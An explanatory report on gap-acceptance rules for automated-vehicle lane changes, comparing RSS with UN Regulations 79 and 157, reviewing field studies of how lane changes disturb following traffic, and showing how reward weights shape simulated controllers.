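Under RSS, who has to act depends on which distance became unsafe last. A driver who gets too close to a car already in the lane has made the lengthways distance unsafe and must brake. If a driver moves sideways in front of a car that was already too close behind, the sideways distance became unsafe last, and the driver who is moving across must stop doing so. In the truck scene, the automated car would have only half the required distance if it moved over, so it must stay in its lane and would be responsible for a resulting crash if it didn't. With a gap of 130 m it could move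 over, and the new follower would then have to keep the distance. In either case, the new follower would still have to avoid a crash if it could do so without causing another, as RSS requires of everyone.

RSS never requires the front car to speed up for a car approaching from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that such a duty could conflict with the duty to brake for a car ahead. Under the rules, each nearby car sets an upper limit on the automated car's acceleration, and the automated car can satisfy all the limits by keeping to the lowest. If it is to accelerate to 30 m/s as a courtesy to the new follower, another part of its software has to make it do so.

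*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an attempt to separate acceptable, assertive driving from unacceptable, aggressive driving, and calls this a social distinction because it depends on what a society accepts. In practice, the distinction depends on four numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set them, and that the values can differ between automated and human-driven cars and between dry and icy roads. The table shows how much changing one assumption alters the required lag gap in the truck scene.

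| Change to the assumptions | Required lag gap |
|---|---|
| None | 120 m |
| Automated car could stop instantly | 159 m |
| Follower does not accelerate while reacting | 103 m |
| Follower reacts in 0.5 s | 96 m |
| Automated car never brakes harder than 4 m/s² | 81 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 77 m |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² | 56 m |

The available 60 m is enough only in the last row. The follower's braking matters most, and the automated car can neither measure nor improve it. The automated car's own quick reactions and good brakes help only with the gap ahead. With the original values, it should be 87 m behind the truck but is only 40 m behind. If it can count on reacting in 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², it needs only 39 m. Automation therefore shortens the required lead gap much more than the required lag gap, as long as a human is driving the car behind.

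Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid overcaution. They give the example of a careful but useless rule that lets a car change lanes only if it can do so without disturbing anyone else, which they say would block traffic. With the values used here, RSS is stricter than that rule. It would forbid the change even if the automated car accelerated at 1 m/s² to 30 m/s as it moved over, which would allow the new follower to keep its speed.

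### The UN formula

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers, among other things, driver assistance that changes lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. The system must cancel the change if an approaching vehicle would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 s after the manoeuvre begins, to stay at least one second's travel behind. The critical distance is

d = (v₁ − v₂)t + (v₁ − v₂)²/(2b) + v₂g

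where t is 0.4 s, b is 3 m/s² and g is 1 s. The first term is the distance the new follower gains before braking, the second is what it gains while slowing to the lane changer's speed, and the third is the gap that remains. In the truck scene these come to 2, 4.2 and 25 m, or about 31 m in total.

A reaction time of 0.4 s would be very short for a human, but it is counted only from when a front tyre reaches the lane line, and by then the indicator has been on for at least 3 s. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows the 0.4 s only if the car has been moving sideways for at least 1 s with the approaching vehicle in full view of its sensors. Otherwise the reaction time is 1.4 s, which raises the critical distance in the truck scene to 36 m.

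The braking limit of 3 m/s² is slightly stricter than MOBIL's usual 4 m/s². In the truck scene, with a 60 m gap, the new follower could meet the UN condition by braking at only about 0.4 m/s².

A lane that looks empty may have a fast car just beyond the range of the sensors. Regulation 79 requires a rearward range of at least 55 m and assumes that a vehicle doing 130 km/h could be at the edge of it. A system with the minimum range is therefore not normally allowed to change lanes below about 85 km/h. A car stuck behind the truck at 22 m/s (79 km/h) would have to stay there even if the left lane were empty. It could move over if it detected another vehicle in that lane within its range, at a safe distance, presumably because that vehicle would block any unseen car behind it. A longer sensor range removes this restriction.

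### Regulation 157 and lane changes that are not urgent

Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. It covers speeds up to 130 km/h and includes some systems that can change lanes. It keeps the limits of 3 m/s² and 1 s but adds that the car must aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down at all, particularly when the lane change is not urgent. It gives overtaking a slower vehicle as an example of a non-urgent change, and this is the purpose of the automated car's planned lane change in the truck scene.

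The 60 m gap is well above the numerical limit, but a car that pulled out and stayed at 25 m/s would go against this aim, since the new follower would have to slow down by 5 m/s. Accelerating to 30 m/s would meet it. The regulation does not define how much a car must do to meet the aim, and it accepts some braking where traffic makes it necessary, so two manufacturers could read the same sentence and build cars that behave quite differently.

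The required gap also shrinks when a lane change is urgent. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must stop the car, somewhere safe if possible. When changing lanes towards the hard shoulder at that point, the car should aim not to make others brake harder than 3.7 m/s², and a gap of half a second can be enough. At the speeds in the truck scene, the required distance could fall to 16 m. Regulators in effect expect other drivers to accommodate a mandatory lane change more than a discretionary one.

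Regulation 157 is stricter than Regulation 79 when the sensors detect nothing in the target lane. The car must assume that a vehicle at the edge of its sensor range is travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, an automated car at 25 m/s must be able to detect vehicles about 96 m behind it before moving into an empty lane. If it slows to 22 m/s behind the truck, this distance rises to 115 m, so a car that slows while waiting to change lanes needs rear sensors with a longer range.

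### Why 60 m passes one rule and fails the other

The UN formula gives a new follower enough room to adjust to a slower car. The distance it requires comes mostly from the difference in speed between the two cars, plus the one-second gap left at the end. RSS gives the follower enough room to come to a complete stop while the slower car brakes as hard as it can, and it assumes that the follower's brakes are half as strong as those of the car in front.

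Suppose the automated car pulls out with the 60 m gap and then brakes to a halt at 8 m/s². A new follower who holds 30 m/s for one second and then brakes at 6.5 m/s² will just avoid it. One who brakes at only 4 m/s² will hit it at about 19 m/s (67 km/h). At 31 m, the smallest gap the UN rule permits, the follower would have to brake at more than 11 m/s², which is beyond most cars even on a dry road, so sudden hard braking by the automated car would probably cause a serious crash.

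How much this matters depends on how likely the automated car is to brake hard just after changing lanes. In the truck scene the lane ahead is clear, so it has little reason to. If it has moved in behind a queue that is already slowing, it may have to brake almost at once. RSS requires the same lag gap in both cases, although the car can detect which case it is in. Regulation 157 partly addresses the problem by limiting the car's braking. The car may not brake harder than 2 m/s² during the change, and if the vehicle behind ends up too close, the car may not increase its braking for at least 2 seconds afterwards. Both limits have exceptions, including for an imminent collision, when hard braking is most likely.

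The one-second gap also gives some protection in the worst case. Once both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 25 m apart, a follower who reacts within a second and brakes as hard as the car in front will stop in time. RSS requires a larger gap because it assumes the follower brakes only half as hard as the car in front.

For a discretionary lane change with a clear lane ahead, 120 m looks excessive. The UN minimum is defensible as a limit, but it looks too small as a normal target when the change would save only a few seconds. A sensible lag gap probably depends on the lead gap, which neither formula includes.

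### The rules in force in 2026

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and 57 parties apply it, according to United Nations treaty records. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) records that the countries present adopted a further restriction without opposition. It limits regular lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of a vehicle approaching from behind. Regulation 171, for driver assistance, also limits which gaps a system may take.

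The new global rules are less specific. On 24 June 2026, UNECE adopted a framework that includes Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft regulation requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

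A companion text, draft UN Regulation 185, is meant for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Countries can still object to it, and the United Nations will treat it as adopted unless more than one-fifth of those concerned do. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. The global technical regulation does not bind anyone directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and can notify the UN if it finds it cannot do so.

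A manufacturer working under the new framework will therefore have to choose a minimum gap and justify it, which it could do using RSS, the formula in Regulation 157 or a method of its own. Allowing this choice is more sensible than setting one fixed distance for every situation, but it makes vehicles harder to compare. An authority reviewing a safety case will also need to check the assumed reaction times and braking as carefully as the resulting gap.

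### When a strict rule becomes overcaution

In dense traffic, the difference between the two distances decides whether a car can change lanes at all. Suppose cars in the left lane travel at 30 m/s with an average headway of 2 s, or one car every 60 m. If the headways follow an exponential distribution, which is what results when cars arrive independently of one another, the share of gaps longer than d metres is

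share = e^(−d/60)

For the 120 m of RSS this gives about 14%, and for the 31 m of the UN formula about 60%.

The estimate leaves out the length of the cars and the lead gap. RSS requires a lead gap of 61 m to a new leader travelling at 30 m/s. Including this gap and a length of 5 m for each car cuts the RSS share to about 4%. With a lead gap of one second, or 25 m, the UN share falls to about 33%.

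Real headways also differ from an exponential distribution because drivers do not follow at almost zero distance, and in heavy traffic the spacing becomes more even, which makes very long gaps rarer. In the extreme case, with cars exactly 60 m apart, every lag gap would satisfy the UN formula and none would satisfy RSS. Most drivers in such traffic would themselves fail RSS, since it requires 103 m between two cars both travelling at 30 m/s.

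The waiting times differ even more than the shares. For a car already stuck at 22 m/s behind the truck, the required lag gap rises to 129 m under RSS and 36 m under the UN formula. If traffic arrives at random and the lead gap is ignored, the average wait is about 40 seconds under RSS and less than 2 seconds under the UN formula. A car that would otherwise cruise at 25 m/s loses only about 5 seconds in a 40-second wait, but this can happen again at every truck, and it also delays anyone queuing behind. Requiring the larger gap is overcautious if it adds little safety.

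Germany proposed changing the version of the UN formula in Regulation 79 because it "requires gaps that under some traffic conditions don't usually occur", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Germany also objected that the formula ignores how the vehicles' speeds change during the manoeuvre. Its proposal would have let manufacturers use their own formula if they kept to the same safety principle, but another document later superseded the proposal. Regulation 157 does require the assessment to take the lane changer's own acceleration or braking into account.

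Strict following distances can also cause problems after a lane change. If another driver moves in 40 m ahead of an automated car that is trying to keep a 100 m gap, the car can brake hard to restore the gap, which may start a traffic wave, or it can drop back gently and stay too close for a while. Regulation 157 requires the car to drop back gently unless there is an emergency.

### The freezing robot problem

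Trautman and Krause described an extreme form of overcaution in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), a study of robots in crowds. A typical planner predicted where each pedestrian might go and kept the robot out of all those places. In a dense enough crowd, those places blocked every way forward, so the robot stopped or made pointless detours, although people were walking through the same crowd without difficulty.

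Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person more accurately would not address the cause of the problem. Even with perfect predictions, there might be no free path if everyone carried on without adjusting. People get through because they make room for one another. Trautman and Krause therefore had their planner predict everyone's movements jointly, including how people would adjust to the robot. On recordings of pedestrians outside a building, the planner performed about as well as the people or better.

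A car that cannot find a gap can follow the truck indefinitely, so it is not literally frozen, though it comes much closer to freezing in a lane that is about to end. The argument still applies, because in the evenly spaced traffic described above, a car using RSS will never find a 120 m gap unless somebody makes one. A driver in the left lane could open the extra 60 m by travelling 2 m/s slower for half a minute, which would somewhat delay everyone behind.

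Both safety rules rely on some cooperation. The UN formula assumes that the new follower will brake at up to 3 m/s² when a slower car appears, and RSS assumes that every driver will brake at b₁ in an emergency. A planner like the one Trautman and Krause proposed relies on more cooperation, because it may move towards a gap that is still too small if it predicts that the gap will grow.

The danger is that the other driver may not have noticed. Suppose the lag gap is 15 m, the automated car is travelling at 25 m/s and the new follower at 30 m/s. If the driver behind eases off, the gap opens and the manoeuvre looks skilful, but if that driver is looking at a phone and continues without slowing, the gap closes in 3 seconds, which is less time than any of the assisted cars in Nashville needed to change lanes.

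A safer approach is for the car to ask for room by signalling and moving towards the line within its own lane, then cross only after the driver behind has slowed and the gap meets the safety rule. One of the principles behind RSS is that "right-of-way is given, not taken". Regulation 157 permits this approach, since a car may begin the procedure when it expects enough space to become available shortly, provided that it does not force anyone to brake unreasonably. The car may also abandon the change partway and steer back if traffic allows. This approach takes a few seconds longer than trusting the prediction, and the car has to keep checking until it is across, because a driver who slowed for some other reason may speed up again.

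An automated vehicle has more reason to wait than a human driver does. When one person wrongly expects to be let in, the mistake usually affects only that lane change, but a fleet running the same software will repeat it wherever a similar gap appears. In addition, if a planner has learned how often people make room from recordings of human drivers, its estimates depend on people treating an automated car the same way.

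## Recordings of traffic: what one lane change does to the cars behind

In 2002, the traffic theorist Gordon Newell published a very simple car-following model that shows how fast a traffic wave travels backwards. Each driver repeats the path of the car ahead after a time shift τ and a distance shift d. If L(t) is the leader's position at time t and F(t) is the follower's, then

F(t + τ) = L(t) − d

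Ahn, Cassidy and Laval (2004), in *Verification of a simplified car-following theory*, tested the rule on vehicles leaving long queues at traffic lights. Each vehicle followed essentially the same path as the vehicle ahead, shifted in time and space.

Suppose τ is 1.5 s and d is 7 m, roughly a car's length plus the gap drivers leave when stopped. When the leader slows at some point on the road, the follower slows 1.5 s later and 7 m before that point. The next driver slows another 1.5 s later and another 7 m back. The slowdown therefore travels backwards at d/τ = 7/1.5 = 4.7 m/s, or about 17 km/h, however fast the traffic is moving.

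The cars keep moving forwards. In a column travelling at 30 m/s, the model puts the front bumpers d + vτ = 52 m apart, so the tenth follower is 520 m behind the leader when the leader slows. The tenth driver covers 450 m in the next 15 seconds and then slows 70 m short of where the leader did, probably without having seen the cause.

The calculated speed is realistic. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) analysed 47 hours of camera recordings from 6.75 km of Interstate 24 in Tennessee. Waves that travelled at least half a mile mostly averaged 16 to 21 km/h. The front of a wave usually moved a little faster than its tail, so the waves grew longer. Newell's model does not reproduce this growth if all drivers are alike, because each driver copies the slowdown exactly.

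### Why one lane loses room and the other gains it

In Newell's model, each car needs d + vτ of road, which is 22 m at 10 m/s. If a car moves in between two others that are at their normal spacing, the new follower and every car behind it must drop back 22 m. In the original lane, every car behind the departing one can move up 22 m. When both lanes are equally full and equally fast, the gains and losses cancel out.

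Real lane changes usually disturb the target lane less, because drivers often choose a gap with some spare room. The new follower may also tolerate a short gap for a while and gradually restore the normal one, which traffic engineers call relaxation. Duret, Ahn and Buisson (2010), in *Passing rates to measure relaxation and impact of lane-changing in congestion*, found that relaxation takes about 15 seconds and that the disturbance has no lasting effect on the state of the traffic.

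A lane changer that enters more slowly than the traffic around it causes a further loss. Laval and Daganzo (2004), in *Multi-Lane Hybrid Traffic Flow Model*, treat such a vehicle as a temporary moving bottleneck. While it accelerates, the cars ahead pull away and leave an empty stretch, or void, that nobody behind can reach. If the vehicle starts Δ slower than its new lane and accelerates steadily at a, the void grows to

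Δ²/(2a)

A car that pulls out at 22 m/s into a lane moving at 30 m/s and accelerates at 1 m/s² opens a void of 32 m ahead of it. With the same acceleration, a car that leaves a queue at 5 m/s to join a lane moving at 15 m/s opens a void of 50 m. This second void takes 3.3 seconds to pass any point on the road, enough time for one or two more cars to pass.

Because the speed difference is squared, halving it cuts the void to a quarter. An automated car can therefore disturb the drivers behind much less by speeding up before it enters their lane. In the truck scene, however, it has little room to do this safely, because it would be accelerating towards the back of the truck.

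### Measuring the effect of a single lane change

Hou and colleagues tried to measure everything that one discretionary lane change does to the traffic behind it. The version of their study published in 2026 uses Zen Traffic Data, which gives each vehicle's position ten times a second on three stretches of Japanese expressway. Each stretch is 1.6 to 2.7 km long and has a driving lane for slower traffic and a passing lane. The recordings total 16 hours.

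A disturbance can travel beyond the stretch of road that a recording covers, and the widely used NGSIM recordings cover at most 640 m. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) mentions that the Japanese road includes sags, where a downhill stretch turns uphill. Drivers tend to lose speed there without noticing, so some slowdowns in the data are unrelated to lane changes.

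Hou and colleagues kept only isolated lane changes, in which no vehicle further back moved into either lane during the 50 seconds before or after. This left 228. For each one, they identified the affected followers in five steps:

1. They fitted Newell's τ to each follower and added up the values along the line of cars, which gave the time when the disturbance could first reach each vehicle.
2. For every half-second, they compared the distance the follower covered with the distance covered by a reference car. This was the new leader in the target lane and the old leader in the original lane. A slowdown that affected both the follower and the reference car partly cancelled out.
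3. They used the period before the disturbance could arrive to set a normal range for this difference, and marked later half-seconds outside the range as abnormal.
4. They counted a follower as affected only if an abnormal spell lasted longer than the longest one in the earlier period.
5. They worked back through the traffic until two followers in a row showed no effect.

In one example, the new follower's longest spell of abnormal driving before the lane change lasted 2 seconds, so only longer spells after it counted as an effect. The effect on that driver lasted 10.5 seconds. The driver behind in the original lane showed no effect.

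They then calculated two totals for each lane. The efficiency measure adds up how much more or less distance each affected follower covered than the reference car, counting only the part outside the normal range. The safety measure uses the share of time a follower spends with a time to collision of 4.5 seconds or less. For each affected follower, they subtracted the share in an equally long period just before the affected period from the share during it, then added up the differences.

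| Average per lane change (95% confidence interval) | Target lane | Original lane |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the effect | 23.8 s (21.9 to 25.6) | 25.0 s (23.3 to 26.7) |
| Vehicles affected | 5.6 (5.1 to 6.1) | 5.3 (4.8 to 5.8) |
| Total distance lost or gained | −10.8 m (−21.4 to −0.2) | +4.7 m (−6.4 to +15.9) |
| Added unsafe exposure | +4.6% (+1.1 to +8.3) | +2.1% (−0.6 to +4.9) |

### What the metres and percentages mean

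The 10.8 m is a total for all the affected drivers in the target lane. A car at 25 m/s covers that distance in 0.4 seconds, so each of the five or six drivers loses less than a tenth of a second. The automated car in the truck scene saves a little over a second by not waiting. If the average applied there, the lane change would save the automated car more time than the drivers behind it lost in total.

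The effect varied widely between lane changes, though. The median effect on distance was zero in both lanes. In a quarter of the lane changes, the target lane lost 27 m or more (about a second at 25 m/s), and in another quarter it gained at least 13 m. For the two lanes together, the average was a loss of 6.1 m, with a confidence interval from a loss of 20.9 m to a gain of 9.8 m. The recordings therefore do not establish that an isolated discretionary lane change slows traffic overall.

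The loss is also much smaller than Newell's model predicts for a lane with no spare room. At 10 m/s, the first follower alone would drop back 22 m under the model, but Hou and colleagues measured an average of 2.1 m. Drivers probably chose large gaps. The method also ignores anything within the normal range, so it may understate small losses.

Those 2.1 m are about a fifth of the target lane's total loss. Drivers further back, whom MOBIL leaves out, lost the rest. In the original lane, the first follower received 3.5 of the 4.7 m gained. The totals are too uncertain for exact shares, but the pattern suggests that a rule limited to the nearest cars would count most of the gain from a lane change and miss much of the loss.

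The 4.6% safety figure is the sum, over several vehicles, of the percentage-point increases in the share of time spent with a time to collision below 4.5 seconds. It is not an increase in the probability of a crash. The first follower accounted for 1.6 points and was affected for about 14 seconds on average, which amounts to roughly a quarter of a second more below that threshold.

Only about a quarter of the lane changes increased unsafe exposure in the target lane. The average stayed between 4.2% and 6.6% when the researchers varied the limit from 2.5 to 6.5 seconds, so it does not depend much on their choice of 4.5 seconds. Average exposure also rose in the original lane, though by less and with a confidence interval that includes zero. Drivers there gained room, but Hou and colleagues suggest that some of them speed up to close the gap and approach the car ahead too fast.

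### How many detections are false

Traffic fluctuates all the time, so the method may attribute a slowdown to a lane change when it would have happened anyway. To find out how often this happens, Hou and colleagues looked for moments when nobody nearby changed lanes and treated an ordinary car as if it had changed lanes. They matched these controls to real lane changes by speed, density, gaps and relative speeds, and obtained 150 pairs.

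The method flagged 79.8% of the followers in the real cases and 31.5% in the controls, where every detection is false. If 31.5% of the followers in the real cases would also have been flagged without the lane change, background fluctuations could account for about two-fifths of the detections there. The lane change would then explain only three or four of the 5.6 vehicles in the target lane. This is a rough estimate, since a driver whose speed was already fluctuating may also have reacted to the lane change.

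The error rate is high, but the alternatives did much worse. Without the normal range or the rule about long spells, the method flagged more than 84% of the followers in the controls. An earlier method by He, Qu and colleagues, in *The Impact of a Single Discretionary Lane Change on Surrounding Traffic*, looks for changes in each driver's minimum spacing and flagged 88%. A method that finds an effect almost as often when nothing has happened is little help in measuring how far the effect spreads.

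The controls show how traffic behaves in similar conditions, but not what would have happened at the same place and moment without the lane change. Hou and colleagues therefore describe their figures as disturbances associated with lane changes rather than exact causal effects. They also chose isolated lane changes, which left out much of the dense traffic where disturbances overlap.

### Capacity loss and stop-and-go waves

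The earlier research began with dense traffic around 2000, when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were trying to explain why a bottleneck lets fewer cars through once a queue has formed behind it. On the M4 near London and Interstate 494 in Minneapolis, the flow fell by 6 to 12% where a lane ended. Laval and Daganzo simulated a three-lane road losing a lane, and the gaps ahead of lane changers cut the flow by about 8%, from 2,890 to 2,656 vehicles an hour.

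The same model also reproduced what happens when traffic passes a slow vehicle, which is closer to the truck scene than a lane ending, where drivers have to change lanes. In earlier experiments, researchers had driven slow vehicles along freeways at controlled speeds and counted the traffic that got past. When the slow vehicle was moving faster than 30 mph (48 km/h), the flow rose with its speed. In the model, this happens because drivers pulling out from behind a faster obstruction have less speed to make up and leave smaller voids. *Lane-changing in traffic streams* (Laval and Daganzo, 2006), the journal version, presents the match with both kinds of bottleneck, without readjusting the model, as the main support for the idea.

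Laval, Cassidy and Daganzo (2007) extended the explanation to places where a ramp joins a freeway. Lane changing there increased as the flow dropped, and the flow recovered when signals on the ramp limited how many cars could enter. The timing fits the theory, but the recovery does not isolate the effect of lane changes, because fewer cars were also joining the freeway.

Other Berkeley researchers studied waves within queues. Mauch and Cassidy (2004), in *Freeway Traffic Oscillations*, found that new waves in moderately dense queues were strongly correlated with lane changing. This pattern was weaker in a very dense queue caused by an incident, even though drivers still changed lanes often. Ahn (2006), in *Formation and Spatial Evolution of Traffic Oscillations*, found that vehicles triggered waves on two congested freeway sections by moving into fairly small gaps and making the drivers just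 behind them brake. Ahn and Cassidy (2007), in *Freeway traffic oscillations and vehicle lane-change maneuvers*, added that later lane changes sometimes enlarged a wave already travelling back through the queue.

These waves may also be dangerous. *Impact of Traffic Oscillations on Freeway Crash Occurrences* (Zheng, Ahn and Monsere, 2010) compared traffic before crashes with similar traffic that was not followed by a crash. The odds of a rear-end crash rose by about 8% for each one-unit increase in the standard deviation of speed. In congestion, this variation predicted crashes better than the average state of the traffic did. A driver who starts a wave may therefore increase the risk for people well outside the range of any lag-gap rule.

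### Do lane changes start waves or enlarge them?

The share of waves that begin with a lane change varies greatly between sites. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) describes two analyses of the same recordings from Interstate 80 in California. One attributed all the waves to lane changes, and the other 16 of 18. The second analysis also covered another site, where it attributed only 12 of 35 waves to lane changes.

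Even the high counts need careful reading, because somebody is nearly always changing lanes in a busy queue near a ramp, and an analyst can usually find a lane change close to the start of any wave. A high count also does not mean that a typical lane change starts a wave. A few badly placed lane changes in dense traffic could start most of the waves while the rest have almost no effect, so the small average losses that Hou and colleagues measured are compatible with the Berkeley findings.

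Stop-and-go waves can also form without lane changes. In a 2008 experiment in Japan, they appeared when 22 people drove round a single-lane ring with no bottleneck. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) cites this and a later ring experiment as evidence that neither bottlenecks nor lane changes are necessary for waves to form. *Empirical analysis and simulation of the evolution concavity of traffic oscillations* (2015) compared waves in experiments with waves on real roads. In both, the variation in speed grew quickly over the first few cars and then more slowly, and lane changing did not seem to alter this pattern.

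Whether a small disturbance grows depends largely on the drivers it reaches. Mankowski, Mushtaq and Guo (2025), in *A car-following framework for traffic instability and lane changes*, analysed this using an earlier model by Newell, in which each driver chooses a speed according to the distance to the car ahead, after a delay. They found that disturbances grow if drivers' reaction time is above a critical value and die out if it is below. The critical value depends on how closely packed the cars are.

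On this evidence, a lane change in dense traffic can start a wave, but only if the cars behind amplify the disturbance. In light traffic, the spare room between cars absorbs it. If traffic is already unstable, something else would probably have started a wave before long, so preventing one lane change may only delay the wave. The evidence that some lane changes trigger waves is still fairly strong, because Ahn's explanation involves a visible sequence in which a car moves into a small gap and the car directly behind it brakes.

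Larger recordings may eventually show how often this happens. Ji and colleagues found 61 waves in one lane of Interstate 24 on a single day, more than three times as many as in the Interstate 80 analysis. Many split or merged as they travelled, which makes it harder to trace each one to a single cause. Ji and colleagues still consider the available data insufficient for statistical conclusions about how waves begin.

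The benefit to the driver who keeps changing lanes may be small as well. Mankowski and colleagues simulated drivers who grow more frustrated, and so more likely to change lanes, when the next lane has more room or another car passes them. Changing lanes more often raised a driver's overall speed only slightly. Although the drivers were simulated, the result is plausible for crowded roads, where the faster lane attracts cars until it is no longer faster. An automated car in such traffic has good reason to skip lane changes with a small expected gain, especially if the gap is tight.

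### A baseline from human drivers

People drove nearly all the vehicles in these recordings, so the figures provide a baseline for automated vehicles but don't measure their effect. An automated car might disturb traffic less if it takes larger gaps and matches the speed of its new lane, or more if it changes lanes slowly or brakes to restore a long following distance.

What happens further back also depends on whether the following cars are automated. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) examined an experiment in Hefei, China, in which small speed changes in a line of 25 human-driven cars did not grow into a wave. With automated following, slight variations in the leader's speed set off stop-and-go waves that passed from car to car. Human drivers do not always calm traffic, however, as the Japanese ring experiment had a different result.

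*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) found a smaller difference. At 20 and 30 m/s, automated followers were more likely than human ones to amplify a fluctuation in the speed of the car ahead. Amplification was most common at 10 m/s, but even at that speed, nine out of ten followers enlarged a fluctuation by less than about 7% at worst. Ten followers in a row that each added 7% would nearly double it. Engineers can design controllers that damp waves, so these results apply to particular systems, not to automation in general.

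A fair comparison would apply the same measures to lane changes by automated and human-driven cars in similar traffic, with matched controls for both. Researchers have much less data for this than for studies of how automated vehicles follow the car ahead. Mattas and colleagues call the lack of field data on automated lane changing a notable gap.

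## Simulation: controllers built to balance speed, courtesy and safety

Few recordings exist of automated vehicles changing lanes, so most of the evidence on how to balance speed, courtesy and safety comes from simulation. The human drivers are simulated too, and in most studies they follow simple rules such as IDM and MOBIL.

### Planning a path or learning a policy

The controller is the software that chooses how a car accelerates and steers. One way to build it is with optimisation. The designer defines a quantity to minimise, such as the sum of travel time, discomfort and delay to others, and supplies a model that predicts how nearby vehicles will move. The software then searches for the path that minimises this quantity within the safety limits. In model predictive control, a common form of optimisation, the car drives only the first part of the path and then plans again with new sensor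 data.

In reinforcement learning, the software practises in a simulator beforehand. It starts with a nearly random policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and over many thousands of steps it adjusts the policy towards actions that lead to a higher total reward. Many systems train two neural networks together: an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates the future reward each action will bring.

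An engineer can usually trace an optimised path back to the objective or limit that produced it. However, a good path depends on accurate prediction of other vehicles' movements, and the car has to finish the calculation in time. A learned policy runs quickly and needs no explicit model of other drivers, but training fits it to the drivers in the simulator. With either method, the designer has to specify numerically how much saving a second matters compared with making another driver brake.

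### How the weights change the car

A typical reward for each second of driving is

r = w₁(v/v₀) − w₂b − w₃j² − w₄c

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its desired speed, b is the braking it forces on other drivers and j is its jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes. The last term, c, is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the automated car in the truck scene has already slowed to 22 m/s, and the software adds up the reward over the next 20 seconds. If the car stays behind the truck, it covers 440 m. If it moves left and accelerates at 1 m/s² to 30 m/s, it covers 568 m, and with w₁ = 1 the extra 128 m adds 3.8 points. Suppose also that the new follower has to brake at 2 m/s² for 3 seconds, which subtracts 6w₂, and that the jerk subtracts 2w₃. The table shows whether changing lanes gives a higher total reward than staying, ignoring crashes.

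| Speed weight w₁ | Braking weight w₂ | Jerk weight w₃ | Net reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +1.8 | Changes lanes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −2.4 | Stays behind the truck |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +3.8 | Changes lanes, here and for almost any gain |

With a braking weight of 1, the car stays in its lane even if the new follower would have to slow by only 4 m/s, so in busy traffic it would hardly ever change lanes. With no weight on braking or jerk, the car weaves between lanes. If the left lane is 1 m/s faster for 10 seconds, it moves left to gain 0.3 points, then moves back as soon as the right lane is faster. With the balanced weights in the top row, the car would not move left for that gain if the new follower had to slow by 1 m/s, because the braking and jerk would subtract 0.5 points.

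The collision weight, w₄, can also keep a car in its lane for ever. If the software estimates a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 and w₄ is 100,000, each lane change lowers the score by 10 points on average, more than the car could gain by passing the truck. But with any finite weight, a large enough gain can outweigh some risk of a crash. If w₄ is only 1,000, the balanced car would change lanes at a crash risk of nearly 2 in 1,000 to pass one truck.

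The length of time over which the software counts rewards matters as much as the weights. Over 5 seconds, the lane change gains only 12.5 m, or 0.4 points, so even the balanced car would stay behind the truck. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight instead of ignoring those beyond a fixed time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a reward 10 seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

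### Hard limits instead of a crash penalty

*SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) removed crashes from the reward. Before every action, the controller calculates the highest speed at which the car could still stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as possible, and it blocks any acceleration beyond that speed. It also blocks a lane change if either gap in the target lane is too small. The minimum lag gap is the RSS distance without the allowance for a follower who speeds up while reacting, plus a margin, typically 2 m. In the truck scene, if both cars can brake at 6 m/s² and the follower reacts in 1 s, the required lag gap is 55 m, so the automated car could pull out into the 60 m gap.

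Within those limits, the policy earns reward for speed, smoothness, useful lane changes and keeping to the route. The reward has no term for making other vehicles brake, so any courtesy comes only from the safety gap.

Shi and colleagues add a bonus to the reward when the car changes lanes, because training on the speed penalty alone could produce a car that stays behind trucks forever. The penalty depends on how far the car is below the highest safe speed in its current lane. Behind the truck that speed is 22 m/s, so a car doing 22 m/s gets no penalty. If it moves to a lane where it could do 30 m/s, it is penalized until it reaches that speed. Shi and colleagues' formula gives a bonus of about 20 points in this example, assuming an acceleration of 1 m/s², compared with about 8 points of penalties while the car speeds up.

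As written, the formula may also reward weaving. It divides the gain by the target speed of the lane the car is leaving, so moving to the faster lane earns 20 points while moving back loses only 15. If conditions stayed the same, a car would gain 5 points each time it switched lanes and returned. The researchers report no such behaviour, but their results cover speed, jerk, crashes and missed exits, not the number of lane changes.

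In tests, the policy controlled one car on a loop road in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The car could reach 34 m/s, while the 25 other vehicles were limited to 17 m/s. A test in heavier traffic had 50 other vehicles, and an emergency test made the others brake hard to 3 m/s. The baselines were a greedy controller that drove at Gipps's highest safe speed and changed lanes for any speed gain above about 3 m/s, an earlier learned policy whose reward penalised collisions and near-collisions, and IDM with MOBIL.

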